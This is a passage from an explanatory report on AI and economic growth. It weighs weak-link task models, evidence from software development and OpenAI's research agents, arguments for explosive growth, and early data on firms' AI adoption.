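| Proof of safety | Partly, but collecting evidence takes time | Larger trials, better simulation |
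| Liability | Partly, by reducing the number of claims | Treating AI errors like human ones |
| Licensing | Only by persuading lawmakers | New laws |
| Government purchasing | Very little | Simpler rules, steadier funding |
| Opposition from workers | No, and it may grow as AI improves | Compensation, or a share of the gains |
| Public consent | Only where safety is the main worry | Time and good experience |

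Much of the economy is not subject to these limits. Suppose the fifth of American workers with licences became no more productive, while AI raised everyone else's output by 50%. If both groups originally produced the same amount per worker, total output would rise by 40%. Spread over five years, that would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, enough for an economic jump. But this result depends on unlicensed workers being able to produce more without more help from doctors, lawyers, electricians and other licensed workers.

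## Why automating most tasks may add little output

Most products take many kinds of work, and a shortage of one kind can hold up the rest. If AI drew up house plans for free, builders would still need bricklayers and electricians, and they would finish few extra houses. Economists call tasks like bricklaying and wiring weak links, because production needs them and they limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of the American economy on this idea. The model offers a clear theoretical reason to doubt that AI will make output jump.

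### Tasks, people and machines

In the model, the economy produces its output from a fixed list of tasks. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, then

output = (w₁ × y₁^(−k) + w₂ × y₂^(−k) + …)^(−1/k), with k = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes k about 2.3. Because the power is negative, a task's term shrinks towards zero as the amount of that task grows, while the terms for the other tasks stay the same. Suppose an economy has two tasks of equal weight and does 100 units of each, so that output is also 100. Doubling the amount of the first task raises output to 125, and multiplying it by a million raises output only to 135. If σ were 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task would make output unlimited.

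Firms use either labour or capital for each task, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 60 invoices an hour, at a cost of 50 cents each. The firm switches to software once it costs less per invoice than the clerk, either because the software has improved or because wages have risen. A machine can therefore completely replace a person within a task, but it can't make up for a shortage in a different task, since extra checked invoices don't make up for a lack of truck drivers. Jones makes the same point about mathematics, where computers can invert matrices quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

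### The gain from infinitely productive machines

The model puts a ceiling on what automation can add. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, and let s be the share of all costs that those tasks account for today. In competitive markets, a task's share of costs equals its term's share of the total inside the brackets. Infinite productivity makes the terms for the automated tasks vanish, so the total falls to 1 − s of its old value. Raising this to the power −1/k gives

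new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 0.9%. Labour receives about two-thirds of income, so if AI did half of all paid work, s would be one third and output would rise by about 19% (the March 2026 draft gives 18%). The earlier example of how adoption speed affects growth uses this 19% gain.

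| Share of costs that becomes infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 (today = 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of labour income) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With σ at 0.3, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies output by 2.7, as much as automating the first 90% did. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from the last few tasks. But these gains are small only compared with infinite productivity. If firms automated 90% of the economy in ten years, output would grow by more than 10% a year, which would easily count as an economic jump. The gain also depends heavily on σ. In the table, the gain from automating 90% of costs is more than five times as large at 0.5 as at 0.3.

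### Writing code and releasing software

Software development provides a small-scale test. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that carry out whole tasks on their own.

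With all the tools combined, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many batches of changes, the study's main measure of coding activity. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but released only 1.3 times as many versions of their software.

At each stage, people have to review, combine and test what the previous stage produced. Demirer and colleagues fitted a version of the weak-links formula to the results for autocomplete and got a σ of 0.25 and a weight of about 75% on the previous stage's output. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code could raise output at the next stage by only 59%. Autocomplete more than tripled the amount of code, and the number of files developers changed rose by 51%, close to the 54% the formula predicts.

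AI agents did much better. When a developer supervised the agent, the numbers of files, saved changes and submissions for review rose about three times as much as they would have from the extra code alone. Agents had also begun to help with the later stages. The bottleneck in software has therefore already moved, but it still holds back releases.

Customers may be another bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them.

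The study is good evidence that a large gain in one task can lead to a smaller gain in the final product, but weaker evidence about the exact value of σ. The calculation assumes that developers do not shift their own time from writing code to reviewing it, and the data exclude much of the software that companies write for their own use. The main estimates also cover only about 30 weeks after adoption, which is too little time for most firms to reorganise.

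### How easily tasks replace one another

For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review found an average elasticity of 0.3, and more recent studies estimate it at between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because these estimates also include the labour firms save by automating more tasks.

Computing provides a second piece of evidence that σ is below 1. The share of American business income that went to the owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Firms used vastly more computing power, but its price fell faster than their use grew. If σ were above 1, the share would have risen as computing became cheaper. AI might behave differently, because a computer running an AI system can take over more kinds of work than one running a spreadsheet.

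Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that σ between remote work (work people can do from home on a computer) and all other work is probably well above 1. When about a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, output fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working. Studies of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones also give values of 1 to 3, or about 4 after correcting for selective publication.

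Neither comparison fits the question well. The pandemic showed that people could do many tasks from home, such as teaching by video, but it didn't show that an economy could manage with less of the other tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges this reading and fairly replies that it would mean AI could do a larger share of work. The studies of skilled workers measure how well one group of people can replace another, which is different from how well more of one task can make up for less of another. A lawyer might be able to do a receptionist's job, but drafting more contracts would not make up for having nobody to greet visitors.

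Epoch AI's results depend heavily on σ. It assumes that 34% of tasks are remote, that AI multiplies the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced workers move to other tasks. Output then roughly doubles if σ is 0.5, which Epoch AI treats as a pessimistic minimum, and rises more than tenfold if σ is 10. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the same calculation gives a rise of about 50%.

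*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for the Anthropic Institute scenarios described earlier, and notes that some published estimates are below 1 and others above. The evidence favours a value below 1 but cannot show whether 0.3 or 0.5 is more accurate.

### Where the freed workers go

The formula for infinite productivity understates the gain because it leaves out the other work people could do once AI takes over their tasks. In the example where AI takes over half of all paid work, those people could move into the other half, doubling the labour available for each remaining human task.

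If all the workers replaced by AI moved to the rest of the economy and were as productive as the workers already there, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. If firms also doubled the capital used there, output would reach about 2.4 times its old level. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the work people do after AI replaces them in their old jobs.

Such a large move would take years. An accountant cannot become a nurse or an electrician in a few months, and in Levy Yeyati's model, limited retraining capacity can leave many people permanently out of work. Some displaced workers would also be less productive in their new jobs. The 19% figure is best read as the gain before anyone changes jobs, and the 48% figure as the gain once everyone has done so, with equipment elsewhere unchanged.

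This is a strong objection to using the formula as a forecast, but it does not apply to Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which let labour shift to the tasks that people still do.

### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. A firm gains nothing at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have done. For the whole economy,

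growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs, in percentage points a year. The baseline covers people's improvement and all other sources of productivity growth. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was at most −0.1% a year and machines' lead was at least 3.6 points. By these estimates, nearly all TFP growth came from machines getting better at tasks people used to do.

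They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth.

To get these figures, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over and when. No official statistics record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, such as fitting windscreens in car factories, and then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. Averaged over the list, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which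 means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

By 2023, people did only 19% of the listed tasks but still received 58% of income. If the estimates are roughly right, this shows how valuable a task can become once machines do most of the others.

The estimates are shaky, though, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". A language model has little evidence for judging how much of a task American firms had automated in 1957. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum for machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation may have contributed very little. The 87% also varies with σ, from 57% if σ is 0.1 to 134% if σ is 0.5. The higher figure would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

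### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and part of the extra output funds more research, which machines increasingly help to do. They run the model twice. In the first run, machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole. In the second, all machines improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

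If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep 3% of them.

If every industry improves like computing, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, meaning in practice that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. But if people always have to do some essential tasks, income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that this rate is 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

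The strength of the feedback loop is approximately

strength = (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth can explode without population growth only if the strength is above 1. If people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a strength of about 1. The 4% rate seen in the computer industry gives about 2. By the same formula, a σ of 0.5 would raise the strength at the 1.7% rate to about 1.3, and growth would eventually explode in that case too.

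The exact dates deserve little confidence. In a February talk on *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised by Balsinde (2026), Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead since 1950 at 5 points a year rather than 3.6. Jones's slides from a May presentation show faster growth in the computing case, at 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. In the March version of that case, the simulated economy starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so actual growth would have to rise suddenly to reach 6% by 2030.

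### Ways around a bottleneck

Dominic Coey mainly criticizes the model for treating innovation as spread across all tasks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), he argues that companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding up production. A shortage of electricians would raise their pay, which would increase the reward for inventing a robot that could do their work. This is a good objection, because the model does not let researchers choose the most valuable target. But a larger reward does not guarantee a solution, and machines still do little of the work in childcare and nursing, which have been expensive for decades.

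Coey also objects that, in the model, people and machines never share a task. In reality, a nurse with a good AI adviser may treat more patients, even though the hospital still needs the nurse. If AI helped people like this throughout the economy, their productivity at the remaining tasks might grow by 2% or 3% a year instead of 0.5%. Each extra percentage point of productivity growth would add about a point to economic growth, so the effect could be noticeable but would not be explosive by itself.

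Firms may also find a way to produce without the task that limits their output, as when digital cameras made developing film unnecessary. The model partly covers this case, because a new procedure counts as a productivity gain in an old task. Tilling soil is the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox or with a tractor. A fixed list of tasks is less suited to inventions that change what people buy. If patients came to prefer an AI therapist, for example, a shortage of human therapists would matter much less.

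Firms can also reorganise work so that people are needed less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that let AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person check only the final result. The model still leads to an economy-wide production formula of the same kind as Jones and Tonetti's, which shows that flexible firms and weak links can exist together. The paper assumes that σ is below 1, so it is not evidence for that claim.

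People may keep doing some tasks without limiting growth. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. People might keep playing professional football because fans want to watch humans, but a shortage of footballers would not stop factories from expanding. In Restrepo's model, AI that can do all economically valuable work eventually takes over every bottleneck task as computing power grows.

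*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result. Machines generate data as they work and use it to improve, and under the paper's assumptions the economy becomes fully automated in the long run even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Both results are reasons to doubt that a few human tasks will limit output forever, but they give little indication of whether the limit will last five years or a hundred.

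### The pace of automation

How long the weak links last depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if capital's share of income stays stable,

growth of output per person = baseline + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

With σ at 0.3 and a baseline of −0.1%, the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year gives growth of 2.3%. Growth of 8% would need an automation rate of about 5.7%, which would halve the remaining human work every 12 years. Explosive growth of 30% would need a rate of about 21%, which would halve it about every three years. Firms would also have to buy enough equipment to do the newly automated work.

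The historical record shows no sign of such an acceleration. ChatGPT's estimates put the automation rate in private business at around 2% a year since 1950, and slightly lower since 2000, despite the spread of computers and the internet. But the data end in 2023, when AI agents did very little paid work. Most earlier machines could do only the tasks they were designed for, so each new task needed another invention. An AI system that learns many kinds of work could take over many tasks at about the same time, which is the strongest reason to think the old rate could be a poor guide.

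The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how much the pace of automation matters, even in a model where tasks are weak links. AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6% in the modest scenario and by 32% in the extreme one, compared with no AI. Jones co-wrote this paper and the one with the slow simulations. The two papers differ in σ and in other ways, but the extreme scenario differs from the slow simulations mainly because AI takes over work much faster.

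Physical work may keep the pace from staying that high. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Automating most such jobs would require capable robots as well as better AI. If AI took over half of all paid work in five years and robots came much later, the 19% gain would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, or about 8 points if all the displaced workers quickly found other work. Either would be an economic jump, but growth would then slow until machines could do more of the physical work.

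## The case for a jump: machines that replace labour and speed up research

Those who expect a jump start from the case where AI takes over every task, leaving no human task to limit output. They argue that machines able to do nearly any job would turn labour into something firms can manufacture, and would also speed up research.

### Labour that firms can build

Today an economy can invest in more machines and buildings but not in more people. If capital's share of income is one third, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only 26%. Each round of investment adds less than the one before, and more of it goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Without better methods or more workers, growth eventually stops.

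Suppose a firm can buy machine workers, meaning computers or robots that do everything an average employee does. Investment can then double labour as well as capital, which doubles output. The larger economy can afford twice as many new machines and machine workers each year, so growth does not slow.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how fast such an economy would grow, using American figures for 2019. If labour earns 70% of income and methods never improve,

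growth of output = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

Here, s is the share of output that people invest, and c is the cost of a machine worker in dollars. Investing 20% of output at $15,000 per machine worker gives growth of 30% a year. Halving the cost raises the growth rate by about 60%.

Building takes time, which slows growth. If investment takes three years on average to turn into working machines, 30% becomes 19%.

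Erdil and Besiroglu omit wear from their main calculation, but it matters more than the delay. Their $15,000 figure is based on a chip running for three years. The last column of the table therefore adds wear to their model, with a third of machine workers and 5% of other capital wearing out each year.

| Cost of a machine worker | Growth with no delay | With a one-year delay | With a three-year delay | With no delay but with wear |
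|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 65% | 45% | 33% | 42% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 12% | 10% | None |
| $150,000 | 6% | 6% | 5% | None |

"None" means that the machines raise the level of output but cannot keep it growing, because all investment eventually goes to replacing worn-out machines. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that heavy wear would require more saving. At $15,000, investing 40% of output instead of 20% would raise growth, after accounting for wear, from 9% to about 37%.

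The cost is little more than a guess. Erdil and Besiroglu based it on 2023 chip prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. An estimate of 10^16 would put the cost at $150,000. Neither figure includes a robot body, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. But they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of a $50,000 machine worker to $15,000 in a little over four years. A rush to buy chips could instead raise prices, since new chip factories take years to build.

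### Research that pays for more research

With machine labour alone, growth is fast but steady. If machines also do research, growth can keep accelerating, because everyone can use an idea once somebody has found it.

Ideas get harder to find, but more research still raises productivity. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises American total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.32%, so doubling research would raise TFP by about 25%. In an economy where machines do all the work, doubling every input would double output, and the extra research would raise it another 25%, making output 2.5 times as large as before. That would pay for more machines and research, so each doubling would take less time than the last.

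Growth can accelerate even if some inputs, such as land, are fixed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this happens as long as doubling all the inputs that investment can add would raise output by more than 60%. Land and any remaining human work could therefore together earn up to 32% of income without preventing the acceleration. Human labour alone now earns around 60%.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) modelled research as a network of fields that help one another. Better software makes each AI researcher more capable, and better chips let the same budget run more of them. Research in the rest of the economy raises output, which pays for more chips. A simplified version of this loop is

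loop strength = f × (software returns + chip returns + 1.5 × returns in other research)

The returns in a field are the percentage by which its technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. The variable f is the share of research, measured by value, that AI does. The 1.5 is there because higher TFP also leads to more investment, so a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.5%.

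If the strength of the feedback is 0.5, a 10% increase in research effort leads to a further increase of 5%, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%. If the strength is above 1, each increase is larger than the one before, and growth becomes explosive unless something interrupts it.

Bloom and colleagues' figures imply returns of about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the whole economy. Estimates for software are uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. If the return for software is 1, the strength is about 6.5 × f, so AI would have to do only 15% of research for growth to accelerate. Most of that strength comes from chips. If chip returns fell to 1 as engineers approached physical limits, AI would have to do about 40% of research. If only software improved, even complete automation would leave the strength at 1, the borderline for accelerating growth.

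These thresholds show whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon. Software can improve within weeks, while a new generation of chips takes years to develop and manufacture.

Bottlenecks make the condition much harder to meet, because f falls as AI's part of the work becomes cheaper. Suppose AI does half of research, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5. If AI's output on its half then grows tenfold, that half's share of the total value falls to about 9%. This is below the 15% threshold, so growth stops accelerating unless AI takes over new tasks. Complete automation avoids this problem, because f stays at 1 however cheap the work becomes.

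### AI agents in OpenAI's research

AI companies are the first place to look for such a loop. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's effect on the speed of AI research the most relevant early sign of abrupt gains in capability. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of this research.

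OpenAI is approaching that level on short tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

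If these tasks made up all of research and the agents worked instantly, people would still do 54% of the work, and research would be at most 1.9 times as fast. The true effect is probably smaller. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so they may avoid those that agents would fail. Agents also need more help with longer tasks. More than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). People also still set the research priorities.

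OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August. But the company also had much more computing power by then, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. An experiment on a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, no matter how quickly an agent writes the code for it.

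Agents are not yet cheap labour either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is far above the $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, although OpenAI presumably pays less than list price, and one researcher may direct many agents at once.

The success rate doubled in seven months, which is nonetheless the best direct evidence for the research loop so far. If the trend continues, agents will soon complete most tasks of this length, and the main limits will then be their ability to complete longer projects and the supply of computing.

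### How likely Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is

Erdil and Besiroglu's review is the standard statement of the case for explosive growth. It relies on machine labour, the research loop, and the large one-off gain from automating most tasks within a decade or so. They judge explosive growth by 2100 about as likely as not, meaning a probability of 33% to 66% on their scale. The estimate assumes that AI becomes able to do nearly all work this century, and it is not a forecast of a jump within a few years.

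They consider nine objections and find none of them likely to prevent explosive growth on its own. They give each of five objections a 10–33% probability of doing so: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that people cannot control reliably, and statistics that miss the growth. They give each of the other four 1–10%: unexpectedly difficult research, a preference for human-made goods, the record of earlier technologies, and the laws of physics.

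Each objection alone is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that none of them does is only about one in four if we take the middle of each range and treat the objections as independent. Erdil and Besiroglu give higher odds because they think the objections share a cause. If intelligence turns out to be very powerful, it could overcome several obstacles at once. This is plausible, but their estimate then depends on how much a great deal of extra intelligence can achieve, which nobody has measured.

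They estimate that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do now, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. If land use grew in step with output, 30% annual growth could continue for about 18 years before the land ran out, though permits and construction would be a problem much sooner.

In 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and others built a larger model called GATE, which links investment in AI to automation and growth. Two of their co-authors, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, later wrote for Epoch AI that explosive growth might occur in a wider range of scenarios than they had thought. In GATE, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, around a fifth of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. Either investors were missing an enormous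 opportunity, or the model leaves out much of what makes investment slow and risky. Potlogea and Ho accept that it leaves out some bottlenecks, but they warn that adding bottlenecks until the results look normal would mean choosing the answer in advance.

Erdil also now puts less weight on the research loop. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a financial interest in the question.

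### The Industrial Revolution and the limits of land

Growth has accelerated before. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that, for most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which improved methods and allowed the population to grow further. This loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, more output could restart the loop by paying for more of these systems, which would produce more ideas.

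*Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on an online forum, uses the Industrial Revolution as a more specific precedent, drawing on a 2025 study of Britain by Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson. Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited output because it supplied food, firewood, fodder for horses and fibres for cloth. From about 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly. This growth should have made land scarcer and sharply raised rents, but rents stayed almost flat, which suggests that the economy had come to depend less on land. The essay attributes this mainly to coal and steam power. If AI reduced the economy's dependence on labour in the same way, it would remove today's main limit on growth.

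The timing of steam power is a problem for this account. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Coal had been replacing firewood for heating long before then, and imports of cotton and food let Britain use land overseas. There is better evidence that Britain came to depend less on land than there is for what caused the change.

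There is also no sign yet of a similar change for labour. Workers' share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. The essay proposes measuring the share of human labour in the whole supply chain for AI, from chip design to power stations. If that share stayed high, a larger AI sector would still need many more people. Nobody seems to have made a serious estimate of it.

Researchers also disagree about what the earlier acceleration implies. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of earlier sections) reviewed Davidson's 2021 report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He agrees that growth must once have been close to zero. If the average American income was $3,000 in 1870 and had grown 2% a year until then, it would have been about $410 in 1770 and $57 in 1670, far too little to live on. But he finds the data before 1800 too poor to show whether growth rose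 smoothly for thousands of years or jumped once in the nineteenth century. Only a smooth rise would fit Kremer's loop well.

Davidson argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise to 30% has a precedent. Jones replies that the ratio depends on the starting figure. If growth began at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. The rise of about 3 percentage points is more certain, and the record contains nothing like the 27-point rise needed to reach 30%.

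Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a fair warning against ruling out explosive growth just because it sounds absurd, but the comparison gives little reason to expect such growth.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn how to use them, one firm at a time. AI might shorten this process. A consultant who learns how to reorganise a claims department can work for only one client at a time. If an AI system learns the same thing, its supplier can run thousands of copies that all start with that knowledge.

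Those copies could also do much of the installation, for example by connecting old databases to new software. Besiroglu argues that earlier machines required expensive changes around them, but an AI system able to do everything a person does could fit into existing processes (Clancy and Besiroglu).

Davidson suggests in his reply to Jones that copies of AI experts could provide medical advice, teaching and business consulting without much new infrastructure. Where the law requires a qualified professional, the AI could do most of the work and the professional could approve it. Firms and regions that used such experts would do well, and others would imitate them.

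Some of the most useful knowledge would not spread this way, because businesses keep it private. A manufacturer may forbid its AI supplier from reusing what a system has learned in its factory, since competitors buy from the same supplier. A system also needs access to a company's records and payments, and somebody has to grant that access and answer for any mistakes.

If established firms adapt too slowly, new ones built around AI could replace them, and these could add capacity by renting more computing. But even fast-growing entrants start small. If AI-run firms began with 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would need nine years to reach half of it, or four and a half years if they doubled it every six months.

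New firms using AI could displace established ones in markets such as software and bookkeeping, where customers can switch suppliers easily. They are much less likely to displace hospitals, ports and power companies, whose buildings, licences and equipment a new firm cannot quickly reproduce. AI could therefore greatly shorten diffusion times in office work well before it did so in the rest of the economy.

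### Replacing equipment and waiting for experiments

Benjamin Jones doubts that an economy could rebuild itself fast enough for explosive growth. If output per person grew 30% a year, it would be about 700 times as high after 25 years. By comparison, average American income today is about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Growth on that scale would need new kinds of equipment, and owners would have to scrap factories and aircraft long before they wore out. Those owners, and workers trained to use the old equipment, would have good reason to resist the change.

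Davidson replies that the world could become far richer without inventing new kinds of goods. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, world output per person would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. But he is wrong to suggest that this would need little new infrastructure. Giving eight billion people large houses and travel by private jet would require a vast amount of construction. Some luxuries, such as a house on a particular beach, are also valuable because few people can have them.

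More machines do not always mean more of what people want, either. Jones gives the example of driverless cars, which free the driver to do other things but do not shorten the journey, and could lengthen it by adding traffic. Faster travel would need a new invention, and inventions need experiments, which can be slow. If an AI physicist needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait years for the result.

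Besiroglu thinks researchers could avoid much of this waiting. A company could launch many rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and AI could design better experiments or replace some with simulations. This would work best for problems with many separate options to test. It would help less where each experiment depends on the result of the last, or where the process itself is slow, as in a ten-year study of whether a drug prevents dementia.

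Part of Jones's review is out of date. He wrote that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work, but OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the short research tasks they receive. His points about equipment and experiments do not depend on how well AI can think.

Matt Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of them decisive alone. One industry might lack robots and another training data, while crops still need a season to grow and some customers insist on dealing with a person. He puts the probability of explosive growth at 10–20% even if AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu puts it at 65%. Both define explosive growth as growth at least ten times its twentieth-century rate for a decade or more, which differs slightly from the definition in Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

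Clancy also explains why automation has not accelerated growth so far. Suppose machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year. The people who did those tasks move to the others, so each of those gets about 1% more workers. But discoveries also become harder, so each task needs 1% more work every year to keep the same pace. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

If research gets harder in proportion to progress, growth in this example eventually settles at twice the rate of automation. Explosive growth of 30% would require machines to automate 15% of the remaining research tasks every year. Even at that rate, growth would take nearly 18 years to rise from 2% to 15%, and by then people would do only about 7% of today's research tasks. A jump within a few years would require much faster automation, or large gains from AI in ordinary production as well as in research.

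### The assumption behind each forecast

Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete. Besiroglu assumes this will happen, because companies can expand computing power much faster than a population can grow, and because a shortage of any kind of labour raises the reward for automating it. Clancy replies that this reward has existed for a century, during which research spending rose greatly but growth did not. His own forecast assumes that AI will take over work at about the pace of earlier machines, or that new human bottlenecks will keep appearing.

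Besiroglu can be right only if AI learns physical work and the slow, practical parts of research as well as office work, and does them cheaply enough to repay the cost of replacing the machines. Clancy's view requires people to remain necessary for tasks that make up a large part of the economy, even after companies have spent trillions of dollars trying to automate them.

AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between capability and use. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The size of the gap is unreliable, because small changes in the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The median forecast for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted a year before.

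## What adoption and output data show so far

Forecasts of an AI-driven jump in output differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly firms will hand work to AI. Surveys have tracked that pace since 2023. By late 2026, many firms and workers used AI, but only for a small part of their work, and national output was still growing at a normal rate.

### How many firms use AI

The table's figure for all firms comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reprints US Census Bureau data, and its figure for large firms comes from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The rows on workers and hours come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The last two rows come from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

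| Measure (United States unless stated) | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Early October 2026 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees that did so | 40.7% | Average of six surveys to October 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Working hours saved by generative AI | 2.1% | August 2026 |
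| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI (US, UK, Germany, Australia) | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of workers. If one firm with 900 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, only 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers work for a firm that uses it.

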